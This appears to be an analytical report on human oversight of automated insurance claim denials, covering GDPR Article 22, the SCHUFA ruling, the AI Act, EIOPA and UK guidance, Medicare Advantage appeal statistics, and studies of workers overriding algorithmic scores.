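Suppose a German traveller claims €3,000 from her insurer for stolen luggage, and software scores the claim as probable fraud and refuses it without any employee looking at it. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that the right applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

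The refused luggage claim probably meets all three. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a legal effect as a change in someone's rights or contractual status. The insurer might reply that refusing to pay does not change what it owes. Even so, losing €3,000 would be significant for most travellers, though losing €30 for an umbrella might not be.

Article 22 allows fully automated decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorizes them, or when the person explicitly consents. An insurer would probably argue that it has to decide claims in order to carry out the policy, but it would also have to show why software must decide them alone. That would be hard to show if its adjusters handled similar claims last year, and easier if it received 40,000 claims after a storm.

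Even if an exception applies, the traveller can obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. The GDPR expressly guarantees these rights when the insurer relies on the contract or on consent, and the CJEU held that a national law authorizing automated decisions must guarantee them too.

The rules are stricter for health data. If the traveller had claimed for treatment of a broken wrist, the insurer would need, as well as the contract, either her explicit consent or a law allowing it to use the data for reasons of substantial public interest. It could ask for consent when it sold her the policy, but the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, which is doubtful if nobody can buy the policy without consenting.

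The CJEU also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so an insurer that fully automates a denial without a valid exception breaks the law even if the traveller never complains. European regulators had read it the same way in 2017, and Rijo writes that the European Commission later tried to change that reading.

Companies that violate these rules can face large fines. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined the company in August, after 171 French drivers complained. Uber has appealed. Its software had suspended drivers it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that no human reviewed the deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case therefore did not test what happens when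 an employee approves the software's output without examining it.

### Authority and competence to change the decision

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017, an insurer cannot avoid Article 22 by having an adjuster click to confirm each refusal, because human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". Binns and Gallo summarized this guidance in *Automated Decision Making*, written in 2019 for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. EU law still applied in the UK at the time. According to their summary, reviewers must have the "authority and competence" to change the decision. They must also weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, and consider all the available data as well as other relevant factors.

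An adjuster who can approve only up to €1,000 lacks the authority to approve a €3,000 luggage claim. He could recommend payment to a supervisor, but his involvement would mean little if the supervisor always followed the software's decision.

A reviewer's competence is harder to judge. Binns and Gallo warn that a complex AI system may count as solely automated even with a human reviewer, if the reviewer is swayed by automation bias or cannot interpret the output. An adjuster who sees only "87% fraud risk" cannot tell whether the score reflects a forged receipt or an unusual postcode. He could investigate the claim from the beginning only if his employer gave him the time.

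Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the regulator's further warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The company would need evidence of the reviews, such as notes or access logs. The batch sign-offs that former Cigna doctors described would be very hard to defend under this approach.

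A person may also become involved after an automated decision, when its recipient asks for human intervention. The ICO quotes European guidance that this reviewer must have the "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and must assess the case thoroughly.

The traveller generally gets only one of these two reviews. If an adjuster genuinely examined her claim before refusing it, Article 22 does not apply, so she cannot use it to demand another review. If he approved the refusal without examining the claim, she can still demand a review, but she may not know how he handled it. This gives insurers a reason to describe any employee's involvement as meaningful, so evidence of what the employee did is very important.

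### SCHUFA and a claim score

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its customers made the decisions, much as UnitedHealth says medical directors, not nH Predict, decide when to end coverage.

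The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument in December 2023. A German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision.

Otherwise, the court reasoned, companies could get round Article 22 by dividing the work. The scoring company would not have to explain the score because it had not made a decision, and the bank could not because it did not know how the score worked.

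The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score. If the traveller's insurer buys scores from an outside company, and its adjusters refuse 970 of every 1,000 claims that score above 80, the score seems to determine the result. The outside company would then probably need an exception to Article 22 just to calculate the score. The contract exception would be difficult to use because the company has no contract with the traveller. An adjuster's signature on each refusal would not necessarily avoid Article 22, because the court was concerned with how much the score influenced the outcome.

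The insurer could answer that its adjusters investigated all 1,000 claims and found fraud in 970 of them. One way to check is to give the adjusters 1,000 similar claims without the scores. If they refused only 600, the scores would probably account for many of the other 370 refusals.

It is unclear how much a score must influence a decision for the rules to apply. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's account that lenders refuse almost everyone with a low score. An insurer whose adjusters refused 70% of high-scoring claims could plausibly argue that its case was different.

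The ruling is also less certain to apply if the insurer calculates the score itself. The CJEU stressed the risk of a legal gap when three parties are involved, and that gap mostly disappears when one company both scores and decides. The court's broad definition of a "decision" could still cover an in-house score. But a regulator would more naturally ask whether the adjuster's involvement was meaningful, which might give the traveller the same protection.

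The traveller could also ask for an explanation. In a February 2025 ruling (C-203/22), the CJEU required companies to explain the procedure and principles they actually apply in automated decisions, Rijo writes. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must take the matter to the regulator or a court instead of refusing to answer. The traveller might learn that her score was high because she bought the policy two days before the trip, and could then show an adjuster that she had booked the trip at the last minute. Such an explanation discloses much less than the source code the naviHealth plaintiffs asked for, but it may be more useful to someone contesting a refusal.

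### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's 2024 AI Act divides responsibility for high-risk systems between the company that develops a system (the provider) and the company that uses it (the deployer). Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As appropriate to the system, an overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it from running. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

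A nurse whose login only let her comment on a denial would have a good argument that her employer had not given her enough authority. The Act does not define "support". It might include time and access to records, and a reviewer could argue that it also includes managers who do not punish her for using her authority.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that the duty falls on the provider, although the bias occurs among the deployer's staff and partly depends on how their employer organizes the work. A provider that adds an on-screen warning, for example, has no control over how many claims an insurer requires its staff to review each hour.

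They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator would need some idea of what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and often nobody knows.

These duties will not apply to most claims software. The *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisory authority, lists the insurance uses that the Act treats as high-risk, which are risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. That entry does not cover software that decides claims, such as whether a health insurer will pay for an operation.

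Another entry in the Act covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care. It might apply to a public health insurer that refuses treatment on behalf of the state.

Even the duties for pricing have not started. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems in Annex III, the list that includes the insurance entry.

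### What EIOPA asks of insurers

EIOPA's August 2025 opinion covers AI systems that are neither banned nor high-risk, which include most claims software. The opinion is addressed to national supervisors and based on existing insurance law, so it creates no new requirements. EIOPA expects insurers to apply stricter controls to systems that could do more harm, and suggests more human oversight where nobody can fully explain how a system reaches its results.

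Insurers should document who is responsible for each part of oversight and how staff escalate problems. They should also train relevant staff well enough for the oversight to work. The board is responsible for the company's overall use of AI, and compliance and audit staff check that this use is legal.

An escalation procedure would help an adjuster who noticed that the software had misread a receipt if it led to someone who could pay the claim, but EIOPA does not ask insurers to ensure that it does. EIOPA's section on human oversight covers control of the system over its lifetime. It does not mention authority to reverse a particular decision or protection for a person who reverses one. Its examples of useful records include training data, code and performance, but not overrides.

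The opinion suggests that insurers might discuss AI with "social partners", which usually means representatives of employers and workers. Insurers do not have to hold these talks, but adjusters could use them to object to a target for how often they agree with the software.

In August 2027, two years after the opinion, EIOPA plans to examine how national supervisors are handling AI and to issue more detailed guidance where appropriate. *EIOPA AI governance opinion EU AI Act alignment*, a guide for businesses seeking insurance for AI, reports that an EIOPA survey in February 2026 found two-thirds of European insurers using or piloting generative AI, mostly as proofs of concept. The guide is not very reliable, since it lists fraud detection as high-risk, contrary to EIOPA's account.

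### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. A British insurer no longer needs to meet one of the old article's three exceptions to let software refuse a traveller's luggage claim. It must tell the traveller about the decision and let her make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention.

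If an automated decision used health data, such as a record of a broken wrist, the insurer would need explicit consent or a reason of substantial public interest. If it relied on public interest, the decision would also have to be necessary for the contract, or required or authorized by law.

These rules apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a significant decision. Parliament did not define "meaningful", but it required anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. It also let ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count, subject to Parliament's approval, so in principle a minister could declare that a quick sign-off is meaningful.

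The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance dated 31 March, lists denial of insurance among the decisions that may be significant enough for the rules to apply. For human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
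- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person. If an insurer's adjusters check one refusal in 20, the software alone has decided the other 19. The review must also come before the insurer applies the decision to the customer, and the insurer should record how the reviewer was involved. The ICO describes what a reviewer must be able to do in more detail than any of the recent US state laws, but it does not set a minimum review time or require the reviewer to look at the evidence before seeing the software's conclusion.

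The draft may not cover simpler software. The ICO does not count a system as making a decision if it only applies a rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An insurer with a tool like PxDx could argue that people chose the acceptable diagnosis codes and the software only looks them up. The ICO might answer that deciding whether a patient needed a test, unlike rejecting a payment card, involves evaluating her health.

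The guidance is not final. The consultation ended on 29 May, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on the subject. In *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, so a criterion in the guidance would carry more weight if it were moved into the code.

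Companies may need the push, because the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Comparison with US health law

European data protection law gives people a right concerning automated decisions that affect them, and its test for human review includes whether the reviewer could change the result. US health laws mostly specify who must make or review a denial, and are generally written as if a clinician who must decide also has the power to approve coverage.

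The same reviewer can qualify under one of these approaches but not another. An orthopaedic surgeon who reviews a refused wrist operation without knowing how the software works might satisfy Iowa's rule on similar specialties but fall short of the ICO's criteria on training. A claims handler who understands the software well but cannot read an X-ray would have the opposite problem. The European guidance requires competence, which a regulator could interpret as medical competence in a medical case, but Article 22 does not reserve the decision for a doctor.

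The European rules cover more kinds of insurance than the US state laws. Article 22 applies to claims for luggage, hail damage to a roof and hospital bills, and its wording is not limited to refusals. An insurer that pays large claims automatically may therefore need an exception for those approvals too, whereas most of the US state laws do not restrict automatic approvals.

An American patient covered by one of the stronger state laws gets a clinician's review without asking, whereas a European insurer that can rely on the contract exception may let software refuse the claim and wait for the customer to object. Many customers probably won't object, for the same reasons that Cigna expected few appeals.

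### Protection for reviewers who overrule the software

Among these regulators, the ICO came closest to NORC's demand for reversal "without undue consequences" in a 2019 blog post. According to Data Protection Report's summary, the post said that reviewers should have authority to override the AI's output and be "confident that they will not be penalised for so doing". The post gave the regulator's view of good practice and had no legal force of its own. The ICO's 2026 criteria for meaningful involvement do not repeat the assurance about penalties.

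Article 22, the AI Act's oversight articles, EIOPA's opinion and the UK's new articles do not expressly ban punishing a reviewer. A claimant could argue that an adjuster who risks her job by paying a claim has no real authority to pay it, so the decision was solely automated. If a regulator accepted the argument, the claimant could get a new review or the insurer could face a fine, but the adjuster would not get her job back. EU whistleblower law might protect her if she reported a breach of data protection rules, but approving a claim does not count as a report.

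The GDPR does protect one employee, the data protection officer, who monitors a company's compliance with the regulation. The company may not dismiss or penalize the officer for doing that job, but the officer does not normally decide claims.

The EU's 2024 directive on platform work contains a rule that is missing for insurance. The directive covers companies such as Uber that manage workers through apps. It requires the people who oversee a platform's automated decisions to have the competence, training and authority to override them, and it protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their work. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

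The directive does not cover an insurer's claims staff. The European texts give these staff less protection than the US rule that bars employer health plans from favouring reviewers who support denials.

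## What appeals and outside reviews reveal about first denials

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed all or part of 80.7% of the prior authorization denials that patients or their doctors appealed, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). A different person reviews the appeal and may have more information or independence, so a rate this high suggests that first reviews often go wrong. But patients appeal only about one denial in nine, and the others may be quite different. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), from the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined randomly chosen denials, including ones that nobody had appealed, and found that 13% of the denied authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

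### How often patients appeal and win

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them, at least in part. Patients or doctors appealed about 470,000 of those denials, and insurers reversed about 380,000, or 9% of everything they had denied. Rates differ widely by type of coverage and care:

| Coverage, year and population | Share denied | Share of denials appealed | Share of appealed denials overturned |
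|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024, all prior authorization requests | 7.7% of 52.8 million | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025, standard requests at six large insurers | 12% | Not published | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, 2025, standard requests at large insurers | 14% | Not published | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, 2025, standard requests at eight large insurers | 18% | Not published | 43% |
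| HealthCare.gov plans, 2024, in-network claims after treatment | 19% of 451 million | Under 1% | 34% |
| Traditional Medicare, fiscal year 2022, prior authorization requests | 27.6% of 260,986 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, June 2024, nursing-facility admissions at 19 insurers | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage, June 2024, rehabilitation-hospital admissions at the same insurers | 54% | 31% | 43% |
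| Medicare Advantage, June 2024, long-term care hospital admissions at the same insurers | 65% | 36% | 36% |

The 2025 figures cover only non-urgent requests at the largest insurers, and KFF weighted them by enrolment, so the drop from 81% to 67% in Medicare Advantage may not be a real change. Reversal rates also varied widely between insurers. In their Medicare Advantage plans, Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed denials and Kaiser Permanente reversed 40%.

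The June 2024 figures come from two reports that the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) published in June 2026, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. The 19 insurers covered 29.3 million people, about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrolment, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for post-acute and long-term care.

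The insurer normally decides an appeal first, using a different reviewer. In Medicare Advantage, if the insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent review organization. Medicaid and marketplace plans have no automatic outside review. KFF cites the inspector general's suggestion that Medicare Advantage insurers may review appeals more carefully because they know an outsider will check the ones they reject. That could explain part of the gap between 67% and the lower rates in the other two markets.

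The marketplace claims in the table are bills for care that patients had already received. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for denying in-network claims concerned medical necessity. Another 25% were administrative, such as a duplicate or late claim, and 36% were "other". The 34% overturn rate therefore reveals little about clinical judgement.

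Marketplace patients can take some rejected appeals to an independent reviewer, but in 2024 they did so for only about 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld, or at least 5,881 times. KFF could not calculate how often the reviewers sided with the patient because CMS withholds counts below ten. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

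Even before the WISeR pilot, traditional Medicare refused a larger share of prior authorization requests than private Medicare plans did, but it reversed far fewer refusals on appeal. It required prior authorization mainly for services with a history of unnecessary use, so its refusals may have been easier to justify.

### Claims that doctors and hospitals send back

Doctors and hospitals often get a denied bill paid by resubmitting it. In *Variation in medical claim denials*, Weinreb and Landon (2026) followed 234.2 million claims from 2019, including any resubmissions. They weighted each claim by what traditional Medicare would have paid, so a denied operation counts for more than a denied blood test.

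For hospital stays, Medicare Advantage insurers initially denied 20.0% of claims, compared with 14.9% for commercial insurers and 14.4% for Medicaid plans. They eventually paid 58.5% of their denied claims, compared with 72.8% for commercial insurers and 65.1% for Medicaid plans. Their final denial rate was therefore 8.3%, about twice the commercial rate of 4.1%. The Medicaid rate was 5.0%.

The order changed for claims from doctors and other professionals. Medicaid plans initially denied 15.1%, Medicare Advantage insurers 10.5% and commercial insurers 7.8%. But Medicare Advantage insurers later paid 60.8% of the claims they had denied, so their final denial rate was 4.1%, slightly below the commercial rate of 4.2% and well below Medicaid's 7.4%.

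These percentages are not comparable with the appeal figures in the table. Weinreb and Landon divided the number of denied claims that insurers eventually paid by the number of all initially denied claims, including those that nobody resubmitted. They also counted any resubmission as an appeal, so a hospital that corrected a misspelled name and got paid would count as having overturned a denial. They could not see why insurers denied the claims, and their data excluded post-acute care.

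The outcome of a claim depends partly on which doctor submits it. Doctors with the most low-income patients had 13.6% of their claims denied at first, compared with 9.2% for other doctors, and insurers later paid a smaller share of those denied claims (46.2% against 51.3%). These practices may have fewer staff to correct and resubmit claims, in which case some denials stand because nobody had time to contest them. They may also have coded their bills more aggressively or provided more low-value care.

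### What 100,000 denials can and cannot reveal

Suppose insurers issue 100,000 denials, patients appeal 10% of them, and insurers overturn 80% of those appealed. If every overturned denial was an error and every upheld one was correct, the appeals reveal 8,000 errors and 2,000 correct denials, but nobody has re-examined the other 90,000.

If all 90,000 were correct, the error rate was 8%. If all of them were wrong, it was 98%. In general, where *a* is the share of denials that patients appeal and *w* is the share of appealed denials that insurers overturn:

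lowest possible error rate = *a* × *w*

highest possible error rate = *a* × *w* + (1 − *a*)

The gap between the two limits on the error rate is 1 − *a*, so it depends only on the share of denials that are appealed. Raising the overturn rate from 80% to 95% would raise both limits by the same amount. For Medicare Advantage in 2024, the limits are about 9% and 98%. According to the Center for Medicare Advocacy, an earlier inspector general's report covering 2014 to 2016 found that patients and providers had appealed only 1% of denials and that insurers overturned 75% of those. These figures would be consistent with almost any error rate.

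The true rate of wrong denials is unlikely to be near either extreme, but it is hard to say whether appealed denials are wrong more or less often than the rest. A doctor is probably more willing to appeal when the patient's record is strong, which would make the unappealed denials correct more often. But a stroke patient might accept a wrong denial because she is too ill to fight it and has no family to help, so the lack of an appeal doesn't show that the insurer was right.

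### The 90% error rate alleged against nH Predict

The 90% error rate that the Lokken plaintiffs allege against nH Predict is based on appeals, so it may not hold for all denials. If 10% of denials were appealed and insurers overturned 90% of those, the error rate for all denials could be anywhere from 9% to 99%, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were also wrong.

The reversal rate on appeal covers only the denials that patients contest, so it does not measure how often the tool is wrong. Suppose nH Predict produces estimates for 1,000 patients, 100 of them lose coverage early, ten appeal and nine win. Patients have won 90% of the appeals, but the nine reversed denials are only 9% of all denials and involve only 0.9% of the estimates. Many other estimates might also have been wrong, perhaps without leading to a denial. Measuring the tool's accuracy would require comparing its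 estimates with how long all 1,000 patients needed care.

The inspector general's 2026 figures appear to strongly support the plaintiffs. naviHealth handled half of all requests for nursing-facility admission in June 2024 and denied 14% of them, and insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials for this care, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, presents the 97% figure alongside STAT's reporting that naviHealth uses AI to examine patients' needs.

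But these were decisions about whether to admit patients, while the lawsuit mostly concerns when to end their stays. UnitedHealth also says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization in May 2023, more than a year before these denials. If that is true, naviHealth's 97% overturn rate came from denials made without the tool.

If patients appealed naviHealth's denials about as often as other companies', the published percentages imply that insurers overturned roughly nine in ten of the other companies' denials on appeal, almost as high a rate as for naviHealth's. These figures are good evidence of a problem with nursing-facility denials across Medicare Advantage, including naviHealth's, but they do not support the claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate.

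### Why the inspector general chose denials at random

The auditors avoided the selection problem by choosing the cases themselves. They asked 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which covered nearly 80% of enrollees, for every denial issued from 1 to 7 June 2019. From almost 283,000 denials, they randomly selected 250 denied authorization requests and 250 denied payments. After they removed ineligible cases, such as duplicate bills, 247 authorization requests and 183 payments remained. They drew relatively few cases from the insurers with the most denials, then weighted the results to correct for this.

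Experts in Medicare's coding and coverage rules checked every file, and physicians reviewed the 162 cases that depended on medical necessity. The auditors accepted a denial if one physician agreed that the care was unnecessary, but if the physician thought it was necessary, a panel of three had to agree before the auditors counted the denial as an error. This made it harder to reject a denial than to accept one, so the audit may have missed some errors.

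HHS OIG estimated that 13.3% of the authorization denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval, 8.9% to 19.3%). It estimated that 18.1% of the payment denials (11.7% to 26.8%) were for requests that met both Medicare's coverage rules and the insurers' own billing rules. A sample of 247 cases narrowed the range of possible error rates far more than 470,000 appeals could, because the sample could include patients who never appealed.

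ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, said the audit gave a misleading impression. AHIP argued that insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018 and that the auditors had faulted only 33 of the 247 sampled denials. The first point is fair, because if insurers deny 5% of requests and 13% of those denials are wrong, they wrongly deny about 0.7% of all requests. But at the rate the auditors found, the 15 insurers would have wrongly denied about 85,000 requests in a year. The small number of faulted denials makes the estimate less precise, but the confidence interval already reflects this.

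The audit also found that the appeals process corrected few of these mistakes. Insurers wrongly denied an estimated 1,631 authorization requests that week, and about three months later they had reversed 343 of those denials, or 21%. In the sample, every patient who had appealed one of these denials won. Insurers had reversed 35% of the wrongful payment denials.

The estimates are limited because the auditors relied on records that insurers supplied, and because 2019 is a long time ago for a question about software. CMS has since tightened its rules on what criteria insurers may use, so a new audit could find a different rate.

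### Why a second reviewer reaches a different answer

The second reviewer may have documents that the first did not. After the June reports, AHIP complained that the inspector general had ignored missing paperwork and other administrative reasons for denials. If a surgeon forgets to attach a scan and later sends it with the appeal, the first reviewer may have done nothing wrong.

In 2019, Medicare Advantage patients appealed 7.5% of denials, and insurers overturned more than 80% of the appealed denials, or at least 6% of all denials. In the audit, an estimated 2.8% of authorization denials were both wrong under Medicare's rules and reversed within three months. Some of the other overturned denials may therefore have been correct on the original evidence. The comparison is rough, because the populations and periods differ and the audit's figure could plausibly be as high as 5.7%.

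Even when an insurer reverses a denial after receiving new documents, the first reviewer may not have needed them. In one case, an insurer refused a CT scan for a patient with endometrial cancer and reversed itself five weeks later, after the doctor appealed with more information. The auditors' physicians concluded that the original request had already contained enough.

Reviewers may also apply different standards. One insurer denied a follow-up MRI of a growth on a patient's adrenal gland because its own criteria required a one-year wait for growths smaller than two centimetres. Medicare had no such rule, and the physicians thought the patient needed the scan to check whether the growth was cancerous. The first reviewer may have followed the insurer's criteria perfectly, and could have approved the scan only with authority to depart from them. Software programmed with the same criteria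 would have made the same mistake every time.

The auditors could not always tell whether CMS would have considered such a denial improper, because its guidance at the time was too vague. They counted the denied requests as meeting Medicare's coverage rules, so the 13% does not reflect only careless reviews.

Other denials were plain errors. One insurer refused Botox for a patient with a bladder condition, saying it lacked records of earlier treatment that were already in the file. Another insurer's system was supposed to send certain bills to an employee, who would choose the provider's correct tax number. Because of a programming error, the system chose the number itself and rejected a bill for physical therapy, so no employee had a chance to catch the mistake. The insurer found that the same error might have affected 163 other payment requests.

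An insurer might reverse a denial it still thinks was correct. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that losing before the independent reviewer can lower a plan's star rating, the government's published quality score. If few patients appeal, the insurer may find it easier to give in to those who do.

This cannot fully explain the 95% overturn rate for nursing-facility denials, because insurers faced the same outside review when they denied rehabilitation and long-term hospital care, yet reversed far fewer of those denials. Cost might contribute, since insurers would spend less by reversing a nursing-facility denial. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a nursing-facility stay in 2023, compared with $24,000 for rehabilitation and $43,000 for a long-term hospital.

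### Separating the software from the first reviewer

None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. A nurse may accept the software's recommendation to deny, or reject its recommendation to approve. Both cases are recorded the same way, as a denial and, if the patient wins on appeal, as an overturn. Overrides that led to an approval do not appear in the figures.

naviHealth denied 14% of requests for nursing-facility admission, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. But insurers and contractors denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and only 11% of those from everyone else. A contractor that received a larger share of its requests from these residents would therefore have a higher denial rate even if its software and staff were no stricter.

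The 2019 audit classified some mistakes as human errors and others as system errors, but it did not examine whether software had influenced the human ones. It also included too few cases of each to estimate how common either kind was across the insurers.

The HHS inspector general wants CMS to regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor. CMS neither clearly agreed nor disagreed, and the inspector general still lists the recommendation as unimplemented. CMS has begun a voluntary pilot for more detailed Medicare Advantage data and plans to make it mandatory in 2027, though KFF expects the results to take several years. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied through technology such as AI. Those reports would show how widely plans used the technology, but not whether a reviewer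 could have stopped a denial.

Insurers could examine first denials themselves. In November, *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported that UnitedHealth's latest review had found minor problems with how it develops medical policies but had not evaluated how it applies them. To evaluate their use, the company would need to record what the software recommended, which documents the first reviewer opened, what that person decided and why any later reviewer disagreed. An outside panel could then judge a random sample of cases using only the documents available at the time, without seeing the recommendation or the result.

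Even those records would not show what the reviewer would have decided without the software. To find out, an insurer could have reviewers decide 2,000 closed requests again, showing them the software's recommendation for a randomly chosen half. Suppose the panel found 60 wrong denials among the 1,000 requests with recommendations and 30 among the 1,000 without. Apart from chance differences between the groups, the recommendations would have caused the extra 30. If 100 of the recommendations shown to reviewers had wrongly favored denial and reviewers had approved 40 of those requests, the insurer would also know that they overrode 40% of these mistakes.

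## Studies of people who could overrule an algorithm

Researchers have studied child-welfare workers, judges, physicians and recruiters who had to decide whether to follow software that was sometimes wrong. Some caught many of the software's mistakes. Others accepted bad advice, or rejected so much good advice that they would have done better to follow the software. Very few published experiments have tested claims adjusters or utilization reviewers, so the evidence on whether an insurer's reviewer would notice a wrong denial comes almost entirely from studies of other jobs.

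The evidence on adjusters is mostly opinion. TechSpot reports an analysis by the employer-review website Glassdoor in which 98% of claims adjusters' reviews that mentioned AI were negative. No other occupation in the analysis had a higher share. Adjusters who are content with the software have less reason to mention it, and those who dislike it may still accept its figures if disputing them takes too long.

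### What an override rate can hide

A regulator who wanted a single number might ask how often reviewers reject the software's denials. The answer depends on the share of denials that are wrong (*e*), the share of wrong denials that reviewers reverse (*d*) and the share of right denials that they reverse (*f*):

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Two imaginary insurers each send 1,000 proposed denials to their reviewers:

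| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials proposed | 50 | 400 |
| Wrong denials reversed | 45 | 40 |
| Right denials reversed | 5 | 10 |
| Total overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong denials sent to patients | 5 | 360 |

Both insurers have an override rate of 5%, but reviewers catch 90% of the wrong denials at Insurer A and 10% at Insurer B. As a result, 72 times as many of Insurer B's patients receive a wrong denial as Insurer A's.

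A high override rate can be just as misleading. If reviewers at a third insurer reversed every tenth denial without reading any, their override rate would be 10%, double Insurer A's. If 50 of every 1,000 denials were wrong, they would correct about five of those by chance and reverse about 95 that were right.

Doctors who have dismissed many pointless drug safety warnings from prescribing software may dismiss the next one without reading it. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts, and other work that links alert fatigue to heavy workloads and repeated exposure.

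*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) recommends, but does not test, periodic audits that compare how often underwriters accept the AI's advice with how often the advice is right. Such an audit would distinguish Insurer A from Insurer B, but someone would first have to find out which denials were wrong.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence for human discretion comes from a software fault in Pennsylvania. Call workers at Allegheny County's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records such as the family's earlier contact with child welfare and its criminal history. Part of the score is an estimate of the risk that the county will later place a child outside the home. If that estimate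 is 18 or more for any child, the tool labels the report a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

Some of the scores were wrong because the tool's database queries were returning zeros instead of real information, so a family with a long history could look as though it had none. After the county disclosed the fault, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers had seen with the scores the tool should have shown. The study covered 11,802 reports and left out cases where the law required an investigation, since workers had no choice about those.

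The workers paid attention to the tool. They still investigated about 45% of reports, probably because the county had a limited number of investigators, but they chose more of the high-scoring ones. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

They could tell wrong labels from right ones to some extent, but they still investigated most of the families that the tool had labelled by mistake. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels (*d* in the formula) and fewer than 34% of the right ones (*f*).

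They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported their choices, as social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the reports with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

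De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute much of this to the information workers had besides the score. The workers had the details of the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not say whether people hired later would do as well. That uncertainty is worrying for an insurer whose newest reviewers have never worked without software.

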